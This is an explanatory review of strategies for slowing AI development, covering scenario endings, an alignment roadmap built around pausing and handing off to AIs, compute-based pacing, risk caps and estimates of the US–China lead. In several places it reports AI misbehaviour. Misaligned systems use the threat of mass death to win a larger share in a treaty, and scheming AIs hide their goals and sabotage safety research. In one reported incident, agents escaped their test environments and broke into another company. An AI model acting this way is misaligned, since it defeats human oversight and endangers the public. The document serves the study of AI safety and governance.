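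The misaligned systems estimate their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, so they bargain instead. The Chinese system gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets the last quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. The threat of mass death gives the misaligned systems a larger share than their strength alone would. Better defences would weaken that threat. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that the original scenario underrates such defences.

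A public treaty again hides the AIs' bargain, but this treaty is far more painful. Until the new chips are ready, governments have to switch off about 90 percent of the world's AI compute and search for hidden laboratories and data centres. If the treaty collapses, the misaligned systems will try to take over after all. The author thinks the treaty could easily collapse, and chose the version in which it holds largely because that version was easier to work out.

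The closer race in this version has benefits as well as harms. It makes each company more reluctant to pause, but it also pushes powerful systems onto the market earlier, where their failures alarm the public and the government. Having more companies at the frontier also raises the chance that one of them gets alignment right. Here the safe system comes from a careful company in third place, which the government then puts in charge. The author says they are more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project, which is part of the reason Elaris succeeds.

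Both stories end with a treaty that AIs negotiate and Consensus-1 enforces. This surprised the author, who had first tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. The resemblance is only weak evidence that a unilateral slowdown tends to end in a deal, because the author borrowed Consensus-1 from the first scenario and worked closely with two of its writers. Kokotajlo finds the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty a little too fast and too optimistic, though he often sees similar things in his group's war games. He thinks the United States might instead have kept racing and won, or the crisis might have led to a third world war.

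## How a leading company would spend a lead of months

OpenBrain slows down without having planned to, and works out how to use the time as it goes along. In an alignment roadmap published as a supplement to *AI 2040*, Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen try to set out what a company should do if it planned ahead. The AI Futures Project files the roadmap under "Speculative Analysis", and Greenblatt and Larsen call it a very rough draft, closer to internal research notes than to a finished plan. But it is unusually specific about when to slow down and what to do next.

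Although *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, the roadmap is for Plan C, in which one company slows down unilaterally. Greenblatt and Larsen assume that the company leads its rivals by between one and twelve months, and that its leaders fear AI takeover enough to slow down for several months even if they have to give up a lot to do so. They also assume that these leaders lean towards carrying on by default, and would take a large risk of takeover to improve their chance of winning. The same plan would suit a US government that was willing to regulate its own companies but unwilling to lose to China or sabotage it. Greenblatt and Larsen recommend the plan for anyone in that position, but expect real companies to do something much less reasonable.

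### Four phases

The first phase, preparation, has already begun. It lasts until AI roughly triples the productivity of the people doing AI research, or can do nearly all the work that a fairly senior research engineer did in early 2025. Until then, AI systems are too weak to threaten humanity directly or to transform safety research.

In the second phase, mitigation, AI systems may be scheming, which means hiding their real goals until they have a chance to act on them, and they are now capable enough for this to matter. They are also now very useful, so the company has to get as much safety research out of them as it can while preventing them from doing harm. Greenblatt and Larsen worry most that a scheming system would secretly build its own goals into the next model. Their second worry is that it would sabotage the safety research. Greenblatt and Larsen would also have the AIs work on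 buying time, for example by demonstrating the risks to officials or designing equipment to verify an agreement. If this went well enough, the company might be able to move from Plan C to Plan A or B.

In the third phase, the company pauses general capability improvements and uses most of its lead to make its existing systems trustworthy. It may still improve a few narrow skills that later work will depend on, such as reasoning about questions whose answers can't be checked.

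The pause ends with handoff, which begins the fourth phase. AIs now do nearly all the work of designing and aligning their successors, dealing with rivals and making strategic decisions. The AIs, rather than the people in the company, now need an overall strategy, and the roadmap sketches four ways they might keep anyone from building a misaligned superintelligence.

### When to pause

The main reason for a company to save its lead for later is that a month of safety research produces more when the company has better AIs. In one of his estimates, Greenblatt sets the speed-up in safety research equal to the speed-up in capability research raised to the power of 0.6. Safety research gains less because its results are harder to check, and AIs tend to be worse at work that is hard to check. If AI made capability research 3 times as fast, safety research would go about 1.9 times as fast as it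 would without AI; at 15 times, it would go about 5.1 times as fast. A five-month pause would therefore produce about as much safety research as 10 months without AI at the first point, and 25 months at the second. A later pause would also let researchers study systems more like the ones they are afraid of. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, cites the help of better AIs as a reason to use the lead at the last moment, when AIs are on the brink of superintelligence, though he calls the plan dangerous.

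The company might not get that far, because more capable systems are probably more likely to scheme and are certainly better at hiding it. They are also harder to contain and do more damage if stolen.

Greenblatt and Larsen settle on a threshold they call Min-H, short for minimum handoff. A system reaches it when its general abilities are good enough that the company could hand off to it after aligning it and improving any narrow skills it lacks. It must at least be able to automate AI research and continuing safety work. Because the threshold measures only ability, a scheming system can reach it too. Once a system reaches Min-H, the company uses the pause to make it trustworthy.

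Pausing at Min-H makes sense only if the danger before it is fairly low compared with the danger after it. Greenblatt and Larsen expect containment to keep working somewhat beyond Min-H, but they aren't sure. Nobody knows how powerful a Min-H system would be. Larsen's 80 percent range for how much it would speed up AI research is 5 to 100 times. If safety research needs a kind of judgement that AIs are slow to acquire, they might be far better than people at almost everything else by the time they reach Min-H, and the company would be pausing at a much more dangerous point than it had planned.

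The company should sometimes stop before Min-H. With a long lead, it would have time to pause both before Min-H and on reaching it. It might also stop early because containment was failing, but Greenblatt and Larsen think a company with a short lead should usually accept some risk of losing control on the way to Min-H so as to have more time there.

If American security is bad and China's progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods, a slowdown in America would slow China too, and America would lose almost none of its lead. American companies could then slow to the pace China would manage by itself. They would have to coordinate, since a company that slowed down alone would still fall behind the others. The AI Futures Project's estimate of how slowly China would catch up with a halted American industry suggests that this scenario is plausible.

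There are also reasons to go past Min-H before handing off. Stronger AIs would help if safety research were limited by the AIs' ability, though Greenblatt and Larsen expect it to be limited by how fast people can understand and check the work. A method that reliably prevented scheming in stronger systems would make it safer to continue. The company might also want stronger AIs to pursue another route to safety, such as whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). Emulated minds could do the hard-to-check work at machine speed. The roadmap's very low-confidence estimate is that emulation would take three to five years of massive effort even with powerful AIs, so it is almost hopeless for a company with a lead of months.

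### What six months might buy

Suppose, for illustration, that a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and keeps one month for after handoff, so it can pause for five. Suppose also that AIs can do 80 percent of its safety research 20 times as fast as people can. They can't speed up the other 20 percent, in which people read results, argue about whether to believe them, and wait for long experiments to finish.

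Work that used to take a month now takes 0.2 + 0.8/20 = 0.24 months, so research goes about 4.2 times as fast. In five months the company does research that would have taken it about 21 months before.

Faster AIs would add little. If they worked 100 times as fast as people, the pause would yield 24 months of research, and even infinitely fast AIs would raise that only to 25, because the slow 20 percent would still take as long as before. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The table shows how many months of ordinary research a five-month pause would yield under other assumptions.

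| Share of the work that AI can't speed up | AI does the rest 5 times as fast | 20 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 | 24 |
| 5% | 21 | 51 | 84 |

Even the largest figure in the table would be too small if, as Kokotajlo suspects, alignment would take human researchers more than ten years. To fit ten years of research into five months, the company would have to work 24 times as fast. AI could make that possible only if the slow share were below about 4 percent.

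The calculation leaves out whatever the company learned before the pause, and it assumes that the AIs aren't sabotaging the work. It also treats the slow share as fixed, but a company could shrink it considerably by building its tests in advance, hiring more people who can judge the results, and moving compute from training new models to safety experiments. OpenBrain does some of this when it brings in outside researchers. Beyond a certain point, though, the only way to go faster is to stop checking some of what the AIs do.

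### Why hand over at all

Handing AI development over to AIs sounds a lot like the disaster the company is trying to avoid. The fullest defence of it is Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which Greenblatt wrote with Julian Stastny in February 2026. They claim that people will eventually be unable to contain AI systems or keep up with them, and that a company that refuses to rely on its AIs will then lose to one that does. If the company has to trust AIs at some point, they argue, it should trust the weakest ones that can do the job, because these are less likely to be scheming and easier to oversee.

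The weak systems Greenblatt and Stastny have in mind are about as clever as the best human experts and might still run more than 30 times as fast. A stronger system might do the work 500 times as fast as people instead of 20 times, but that would save little time compared with the few months or more that people would already have spent making the handoff safe.

These first AIs would only need to be aligned and wise enough to make their successors more so, and those successors would do the same in turn. Redwood Research calls this condition the "Basin of Good Deference". Greenblatt and Stastny are fairly confident that something like it exists, but they don't know how hard it is to reach. The AIs would still answer to some group of people or human institution, perhaps part of the US government, which would make the long-run decisions.

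It is hard to test whether an AI has good judgement about questions that people can't answer. The roadmap suggests several tests. Researchers could check whether an AI rediscovers unpublished safety research. They could give it only the knowledge available in 2005 and see whether its ideas about AI strategy look sensible in hindsight. Or they could have it design a rocket without any test flights, then launch the rocket to see whether the design works.

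A scheming AI could do well on all of these tests while waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. The company therefore has to deal with scheming separately, mainly by deliberately making misaligned systems and testing remedies on them. Nobody knows how well a remedy that works on such a system would work on a real schemer.

Greenblatt and Larsen think companies will probably raise capability too quickly and then put off handoff for too long, because keeping people in charge sounds safer. The AIs would end up running things anyway once people had become too slow to follow what was happening, and nobody would have chosen the moment or checked that the AIs were ready.

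In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks how much the AI companies' plans differ from having their own AIs take over the world for the right reasons. Not building superintelligence is the only alternative he knows of that isn't at least as bad. He adds that most companies know people don't want a handoff but have nothing better to offer. A company in Plan C could agree with all of this and still lack that alternative, because by assumption it can't stop its rivals from building superintelligence.

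### Why some of the lead must remain

Rivals keep advancing after the handoff. The AIs need time to make sure each successor is safe before they build it, and they have to stay capable enough to deal with a reckless competitor. If the company used all six months for its pause, its AIs would have to rush from the start.

Redwood Research guesses that, after a good handoff, the AIs would have a better than 90 percent chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. AIs that think 30 times as fast as people could do two and a half years of thinking in a month, though their experiments would not speed up as much. The AIs might also gain time by making deals with rivals or giving rivals better safety methods.

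The company will have to guess how much of its lead to leave for the AIs it hands over to. Another month of testing makes it less likely to hand over to a schemer, but gives the AIs one month less to work. Signs of scheming would justify a longer pause, and a fast rival would justify a shorter one. If the company waited too long, the AIs might not have time to do the remaining work. It would then have to train stronger ones, which would use up more of the lead and make scheming more likely.

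### A checklist from inside Anthropic

*The Checklist* (2024) is an earlier plan by Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at Anthropic and might have to carry it out. He wrote it as his own view and said that most of his colleagues would disagree with at least a few major points. In the first of its three chapters, the company prepares. In the second, AIs about as capable as people "do our homework", which includes most of the research on how to align superhuman AI. The third covers life with superhuman systems and lists no tasks, because by then the company will have succeeded or failed.

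Bowman's outline is much like the roadmap's, but he treats time differently. Staying close to the frontier, within strict safety limits, is perhaps the top priority in his first chapter, because a company without the best models can't do the most useful safety research. He doesn't set aside a lead to spend or name a capability level at which to pause. The company would pause only if its safeguards fell short of its own written standard, which was the condition in Anthropic's policy at the time, and only until they were good enough. Greenblatt and Larsen's company pauses even if nothing looks wrong. It may also have to continue despite many signs of trouble, because its lead is running out.

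Bowman therefore sets a higher standard. Before anyone builds a superhuman system, the company must have "fully, perfectly" solved alignment or something almost as difficult. He doesn't say how it would do this, or what it should do if it hasn't met the standard and a careless rival is two months behind. Greenblatt and Larsen wrote their roadmap for that situation.

Bowman is more worried about who will be in charge. He proposes a "LeCun Test", named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who is sceptical of such dangers. A company's safety policy passes if it would still work after another developer adopted it and put a sceptic in charge of it. The roadmap would fail, because at nearly every step it depends on leaders who take the risk seriously and judge it well under pressure. Bowman also wants outside bodies with no stake in the company to judge whether its systems are safe.

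The two plans also end differently. Bowman hopes that by his third chapter governments and other legitimate institutions will be making the largest decisions. Greenblatt has argued that a company needs a more definite ending. He would prefer to build AIs that people can safely rely on, and then have more than three years before anyone needs to build much stronger ones. Plan C allows only a month after handoff, so it is far from what he would choose if he had more time.

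Neither plan works if someone steals the models, as Chinese spies do in *AI 2027*. Bowman wants the company to be able to withstand all but the most sophisticated state attackers by the time its AIs could replace human researchers, and to meet a higher standard later, when the models are among the most sought-after resources in history. Greenblatt thinks that would be too late. He wants security that can stop a determined state as soon as AIs make research more than five times as productive, because such a model would already be well worth stealing.

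### The odds, and the option of letting a rival pass

Greenblatt and Larsen say that AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of their plan. The 90 percent chance of success after handoff is consistent with this because it applies only if the handoff went well. In a hypothetical case where a company had an even chance of a good handoff, its overall chance of success would be about 45 percent. This is why so much depends on the few months before handoff.

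Lifland (2026), who also co-wrote the scenario, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. He doesn't believe people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI speeds up the research. If he is right, the 21 months of research in the example would not be nearly enough. They might still reduce the risk considerably, and Alexander finds it hard to think of a better plan for a world that can't arrange a global pause in time.

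Given these odds, the company might question whether it should be the one to hand over to AIs at all. The roadmap includes an option called "self-immolation", in which the company stops making its AIs more capable and lets its rivals pass. It then puts all its staff and compute into safety, and offers what it learns to whichever company eventually hands over. This could give it more time for research. In the example, if the rival took six months to draw level and six more to reach its own handoff, the company would have twelve months instead of five. Giving up the lead would also give governments and competitors good reason to believe that its fears were sincere.

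The rival might ignore the research or use it badly. Greenblatt and Larsen find this objection plausible, but they warn that it is also convenient for a leading company to believe. They think a company is very unlikely to choose this option, because chief executives will push to stay ahead. They also think people may well look back on the option as the obviously moral choice.

Alexander attacks a similar idea, which he calls "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness" (SURA). Its supporters hold that a company worried about alignment has a duty to stop even if its rivals don't. He objects that stopping would give up the chance to carry out Plan C well and would raise the chance of a global pause very slightly, if at all. His objection applies only partly to self-immolation, because SURA has no plan for a race that continues, whereas a company that let itself fall behind would keep supplying safety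 research to the companies still racing. But it would lose any say over when the handoff happened and how much testing came first. That loss would matter less if the new leader were nearly as careful and the safety methods took few enough resources for it to use them.

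## How a country could build a lead and slow down

Unlike a company in Plan C, which has to work with whatever lead it has, a government can try to enlarge its lead before using it. It controls chip exports, can punish people who copy or steal models, and can make every company on its territory slow down at once.

A country can widen its lead by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. If American companies speed up, they reach dangerous systems sooner and with less preparation, whereas limiting China's supply of chips widens the lead without anyone in the United States having to hurry. Proposals for a larger American lead rely mainly on slowing China, though some would do both. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, is an early statement of the idea. It treats a tight race as the most dangerous situation and every month of lead as useful for safety.

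### Anthropic's two scenarios

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two scenarios for 2028, the year by which the company expects transformative AI to have arrived. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. When the paper came out that May, Anthropic said the American lead was "at least several months", so the first scenario would require it to grow considerably.

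Anthropic thinks that American policy will decide between the two and that chips matter most. China can't make enough advanced chips itself, partly because it lacks the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. American export controls bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, but some get through. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was possible because the controls covered chip sales but not remote use.

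Since then the government has moved to close that gap. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, published that month. But the same administration could also trade the controls away. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* considered whether the United States would bargain with China over the controls or enforce them robustly, and judged a middle path more likely than either.

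Anthropic also wants to stop distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models. It wants Congress to make clear that this is illegal, and American companies to share information about it with each other and the government. It also wants democracies to adopt AI faster and the United States to export more of it. The exports could partly defeat their own purpose. Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also gives Chinese models a way to spread.

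All these measures would help Anthropic's business by protecting its models from copying and holding back some of its cheaper competitors, so there is reason to check its safety argument carefully. Anthropic argues that when rivals are close, companies release models sooner and with fewer precautions, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. This is plausible, but most of its evidence suggests that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, not that American companies would be more careful if China were further behind. It notes that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. It also cites a US government test in which a DeepSeek model, attacked with a common technique for getting around safeguards, complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

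The paper doesn't commit American companies to being more careful. In its first scenario, they keep releasing much stronger models, and the lead gives democracies time to set rules, win customers and deter aggression. Four months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing a slowdown of up to the length of the lead.

### Compute instead of months

A lead of 12 to 24 months may be out of reach, but *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, concludes that the United States could probably slow down with the advantages it already has. Parrack assumes that slowing down is good for safety and considers only how it would affect America's position against China. In his version of pacing, only research slows down, while companies keep selling and using AI.

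Parrack's main claim is that the American advantage in compute matters more than the lead in research, which has received more attention. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Parrack expects that advantage to last for years. The research lead is only a few months, and a rival could take much of it very quickly by stealing a model or its methods.

Compute matters more as AI takes over research, because a company with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments at once. Doubling the chips less than doubles the speed, since some steps have to wait for others. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, even though more American companies presumably share the national total. He thinks this might make its research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable AI. That is close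 to the square root of 3.5, so quadrupling compute roughly doubles the speed.

By a rough estimate based on the rule, an American company could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed by using the same amount of research compute, about 29 percent of what it would use at full speed. If it used twice that much, or 57 percent, it would move about 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese company, and its lead would grow. It could use the rest for safety and security.

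The United States would also have far more AI at work. If China used half its compute for research and the United States used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left for everything else (8.5 times China's total, compared with 0.5 for China). If three American companies each matched the whole Chinese research effort, the ratio would be 15. Parrack suggests that the extra AIs could work throughout the economy, or defend against Chinese attacks with several defenders for every attacker. This advantage in numbers would help only if Chinese and American AIs were roughly equal in ability, as he assumes.

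Parrack adds that racing might not be much faster than a steadier pace. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, among other targets, and OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity. By his account, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace prevented such setbacks, it might lose little time overall. But this argument would justify only a mild slowdown, enough to avoid mistakes that cause long delays.

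### Three ways the advantage could fail

Parrack raises three objections to his own argument. The first is that China might pool its compute while the United States couldn't. The United States has nine times as much compute as China, so an American company with a quarter of it would still have 2.25 times as much as all of China, and by the square-root rule its research would be 1.5 times as fast. Chinese pooling would therefore remove much of the American advantage, and possibly all of it if the American chips were split among many companies, since a company with less than a ninth of them would fall behind the Chinese project. The US government could respond by pooling American compute, as the president does in *AI 2027*, but that requires emergency powers and executives who don't resist.

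The second objection is that export controls might fail after the United States had slowed down. A single company's advantage is quite sensitive to this. If Chinese companies doubled their compute relative to American ones, the ratio would fall from 3.5 to 1.75, and the speed advantage from 1.9 to about 1.3. If they increased it three and a half times, the two sides would be level. The United States would probably have some warning, because it takes time to buy chips and build data centres, and its companies could move their own chips back into research. A secret build-up would be harder to respond to than an open change in policy.

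The last objection is that the United States might lose its lead by accident, perhaps by underestimating a Chinese project. The AI Futures Project answers that American companies could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent, but this works only if they notice soon enough. Parrack assumes equally capable AI to get the factor of 1.9, and late in takeoff a modest difference in capability could matter more than the chips. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's research slows by a factor of 3.5 when it replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1. A real company that made the same switch could lose its whole speed advantage at once. Extra compute therefore protects a lead better early in takeoff than at the end.

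### Matching China's pace

A leading country that halts AI development uses up its lead as its rival catches up. If it instead slows to its rival's speed, it can keep its lead for as long as the rival stays slow. How much this helps depends on how fast China could go without American models and ideas to copy.

The AI Futures Project's estimates suggest that China would move at roughly half the American speed. The middle of its range for the gap is six months of American progress, which China would need about twelve months to cover once American companies stopped. The table shows what would happen if China kept to that speed whatever the United States did.

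| American speed, as a share of full speed | Time until China draws level | American progress in that time, in months at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 0 |
| 25% | 24 months | 6 |
| 40% | 60 months | 24 |
| 50% | Never | No limit |

The times in the middle rows are too long, because an American industry that was still advancing would give China more to copy. The AI Futures Project itself expects a domestic slowdown to gain about a year at most. But the table shows why a gradual slowdown can be more useful than a halt. Slowing gradually stretches the same lead over a longer period and lets researchers study somewhat stronger systems during that time.

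To match China's pace, the US government would have to know how fast China was moving. It could observe released models, but would probably also need intelligence on Chinese data centres to detect hidden ones. The AI Futures Project would have the government relax American limits if China accelerated and tighten them if China adopted similar rules. China might adopt such rules for its own safety, in which case both countries would be slowing down without an agreement.

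Lifland treats matching China's pace as a last resort. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could go without losing. Parrack thinks a slowdown is feasible even without any negotiation.

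### A cap on each company's risk

The AI Futures Project describes four ways a government could slow down its AI companies. It could impose a temporary halt. It could reserve most of each company's compute for customers and, for example, another 25 percent for safety research that the company must publish. It could allow only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Or it could limit the danger itself rather than what companies do. The project considers this last option ideal if a government could do it competently.

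Under this regime, several independent assessors would get the same access to a company as its employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would cause an existential catastrophe. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and set a maximum. The company would try to stay under the maximum by making a safety case, a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the risk is acceptably low. If the case failed, the company might slow down, withdraw a model, monitor it more closely or switch to a safer design.

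The project's worked example begins when AI can fully automate coding and ends when AI beats top experts at nearly all intellectual work. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the assessors put the chance of irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent. With the regime in place, the risk falls to about 40 percent while the United States stays ahead of China. That total allows each of three companies an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month.

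A limit of 1 percent risk per company per month keeps the total risk near 40 percent only if takeoff still lasts about 18 months. Three companies would then have 54 company-months between them, for a total risk of about 42 percent. If the regime stretched takeoff to 30 months, there would be 90 company-months, and the same limit would allow a total risk of about 60 percent. A slowdown would therefore increase the total risk unless it also made each month safer. To keep the total at 40 percent, the government would have to lower the average monthly risk per company to just under 0.6 percent.

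The 75 and 40 percent figures are guesses, offered only as an example by people who describe themselves as highly uncertain. Gan (2026), who uses both numbers in the economics paper *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls them judgements and treats 75 percent as the top of a range. In Gan's lower-risk case, the risk at full speed is 25 percent, and an equally effective regime would reduce it to 10 percent. Both cases leave a great deal of risk. The AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow at most one chance in a billion of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

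A cap on risk would slow AI development most later in takeoff, when extra time is more valuable, whereas a fixed limit on research compute adds most of its delay early, when AIs are relatively weak. A cap on risk would also reward a company for choosing a safer method that used ten times as much compute, which a simple speed limit would not.

This approach would depend heavily on the assessors, though. Companies would press them for lenient estimates, and a hostile government could use a subjective standard to punish a company it disliked. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, November 2026), published on the same blog, argues against relying on this approach for now because nobody knows, even in theory, how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Assessors would therefore have to rely on judgement under strong commercial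 pressure, and companies might carry on much as before with official approval.

Westover also objects that checking a model before release ignores other dangers, such as theft of the methods used to build it, and might stop a company too late. The objection applies less to the version in the worked example, where the assessment covers everything a company does, not only its releases. But the AI Futures Project concedes that its version might not account properly for theft. Westover would start with blunter rules that are easier to check. One would bar models less than six months old from AI research, and another would limit research compute, perhaps to 10 percent of what companies were spending at the end of 2026. Meanwhile, researchers would develop better ways to assess risk.

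The law could hinder the more ambitious options. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal study, supports requiring official approval for dangerous AI development, but identifies the limits on how federal agencies make rules as the likely main obstacle. Classifying dangerous research as secret would also be difficult, because American courts rarely let the government block speech in advance.

### How large the lead is

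All these plans need an estimate of the lead, and published estimates range from about three to nine months. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, compared benchmark scores from the firm Artificial Analysis in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). He found that the best open-weight model (one that anybody can download), China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI looked only at cybersecurity and found a gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). In Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026), Dan Wang put the leading American companies six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts.

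| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Scores on general benchmarks, public models only | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, open-weight against closed models | 6 to 7 months |
| Freedom Frequency | Leading companies, overall judgement | 6 to 9 months |
| AI Futures Project | Raw capability, forecasters' estimate | 4 to 8 months |
| AI Futures Project | Time China would need if American companies halted | About 12 months |

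The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A benchmark comparison measures how long ago the leaders reached the score that a follower has just reached. It can understate the gap if the follower has trained for the test, or has learned from the leader's answers without matching its ability on unfamiliar work. It also leaves out unreleased models. These include the strongest American models and may include some of the strongest Chinese ones, since Anthropic reports that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models private. Cybersecurity is a narrower test than Raschka's, but it is more relevant to what a government would fear.

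Every estimate of the current gap is shorter than 12 to 24 months. In July 2025, the think tank CNAS (2025) predicted that the gap would widen if technical trends continued and export controls increasingly held China back. That may still happen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind, which would still be well short of what Anthropic hopes for.

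Estimates of compute agree more closely. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI compute at 77 percent and China's at 12 percent, a ratio of about 6.4. Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven and Parrack at nine, while Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts it at ten, counting the total operations that each country's chips can perform. Under the square-root rule, these ratios would make American research between 2.5 and 3.2 times as fast as China's if each country pooled all its compute. Parrack's argument therefore depends little on which estimate is right, and more on how evenly each country divides its chips.

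The gaps between American companies are harder to measure, because each keeps its strongest models to itself. Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind the leading closed models, but Amazon isn't at the frontier. Greenblatt's Plan C assumes that the leading company is two to nine months ahead of its competitors, while in the AI Futures Project's story of a closer race, the American companies are only a month apart. If the real gap is a month or less, almost no company could slow down alone for long, and the country could use its lead over China only through a rule that applied to all its companies.

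### How a lead wears away

A lead in months depends on how much the follower gets from the leader. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) therefore ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States, including through smuggled chips, stolen secrets, distillation and the use of American models for research. They focus most on distillation because it may contribute a lot and looks relatively easy to reduce.

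Distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, is better for catching up than for overtaking, because a model that has caught up has little left to copy. If American companies stopped advancing, Chinese companies would soon have little new to learn from their models. Distillation therefore makes the American lead look shorter than it would be in a slowdown.

Theft is more serious, because a thief who takes the newest model's weights wipes out a two-year lead as easily as a six-month one. Parrack considers the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as such theft remains possible, and cites a 2024 RAND report as evidence that the leading companies are not on track to withstand a determined state. Westover points to a case reported in October 2026 in which researchers from a cybersecurity start-up got inside Anthropic. If security is poor now but improving, a slower company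 might end up with a longer lead, because it would have better defences by the time it had a model worth stealing.

Open releases give away a model's weights without theft. At the moment American open releases probably do little for China's best companies, because Kimi is already ahead of Ergo. Chinese releases matter more, because they let other countries follow the United States nearly as closely as China does. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, reports that people downloaded the Chinese model Qwen three billion times in six months. An American slowdown would therefore have to allow for followers besides China, although few of them have the chips to build better models than the ones they download.

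Faster progress shortens a lead even if nobody copies anything. Suppose China would need six months at its current pace of research to reach America's present level. If AI made its research five times as fast, it would need about five weeks. Anthropic expects the lead to grow instead, because American companies would also speed up and their extra compute would help them find better algorithms. Both could happen, since the gap in capability might grow while the gap in time shrank. A larger gap in capability would help militarily, but safety researchers need time to run long experiments and decide whether to trust the results.

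### Whether seeking a lead makes the race worse

Critics of this strategy doubt that China would let the United States build a large lead without responding. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America can't stop developing AI while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report on how Chinese leaders might react if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. They might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent, in which case the lead would have caused the conflict it was supposed to prevent.

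Bauschard also asks what a country would be leading in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters only if it lets one country do something the other can't counter, and that a higher benchmark score doesn't show this. Liu and Widder question how real the race is in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (2026), and compare the American alarm over DeepSeek in January 2025 with the alarm over Sputnik in 1957.

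Anthropic says calling the competition a race is misleading because there is no finish line. It also expects people to look back on 2026 as America's "breakaway opportunity", and in its first scenario America's lead keeps reinforcing itself. A Chinese official who read that scenario might reasonably conclude that China had to act soon. Anthropic argues that a large lead would make China more willing to cooperate on safety. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He would have the United States use its advantage to bargain for a mutual deal, by threatening to throttle China's AI development.

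Leavy makes the opposite criticism, that slowing down is the problem. He sees two ways to win: owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on, where he says China already leads, and reaching superintelligence first. He thinks Amodei's plan would endanger both. But reaching superintelligence first is a victory only if the winner can control it, and Leavy's argument doesn't help with that.

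There is little evidence on whether a lead provokes China. Years of chip controls have not led to an attack or ended contact between the two governments. Liu and Widder report that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to continue their dialogue on AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. But the American lead was then well under a year, and AI had not yet taken over AI research. China might react differently to a two-year lead in the middle of takeoff, especially if it couldn't tell whether the United States was using the time for safety or for weapons. Matching China's pace would probably alarm it less than trying to pull further ahead, because the gap would stay about the same. But that plan also depends on the chip controls.

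## Safety investment that rivals copy

A leading AI developer that uses its lead well may make its own system safe, but its rivals may still build unsafe ones. The danger would shrink if the rivals copied the leader's safety work. They might do so because a published method costs them almost nothing to use, or because customers, recruits and regulators favour the companies that use it. Neither reason depends on an agreement between governments, and the first might apply even to a developer that doesn't believe in AI takeover.

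### Paying for safety once

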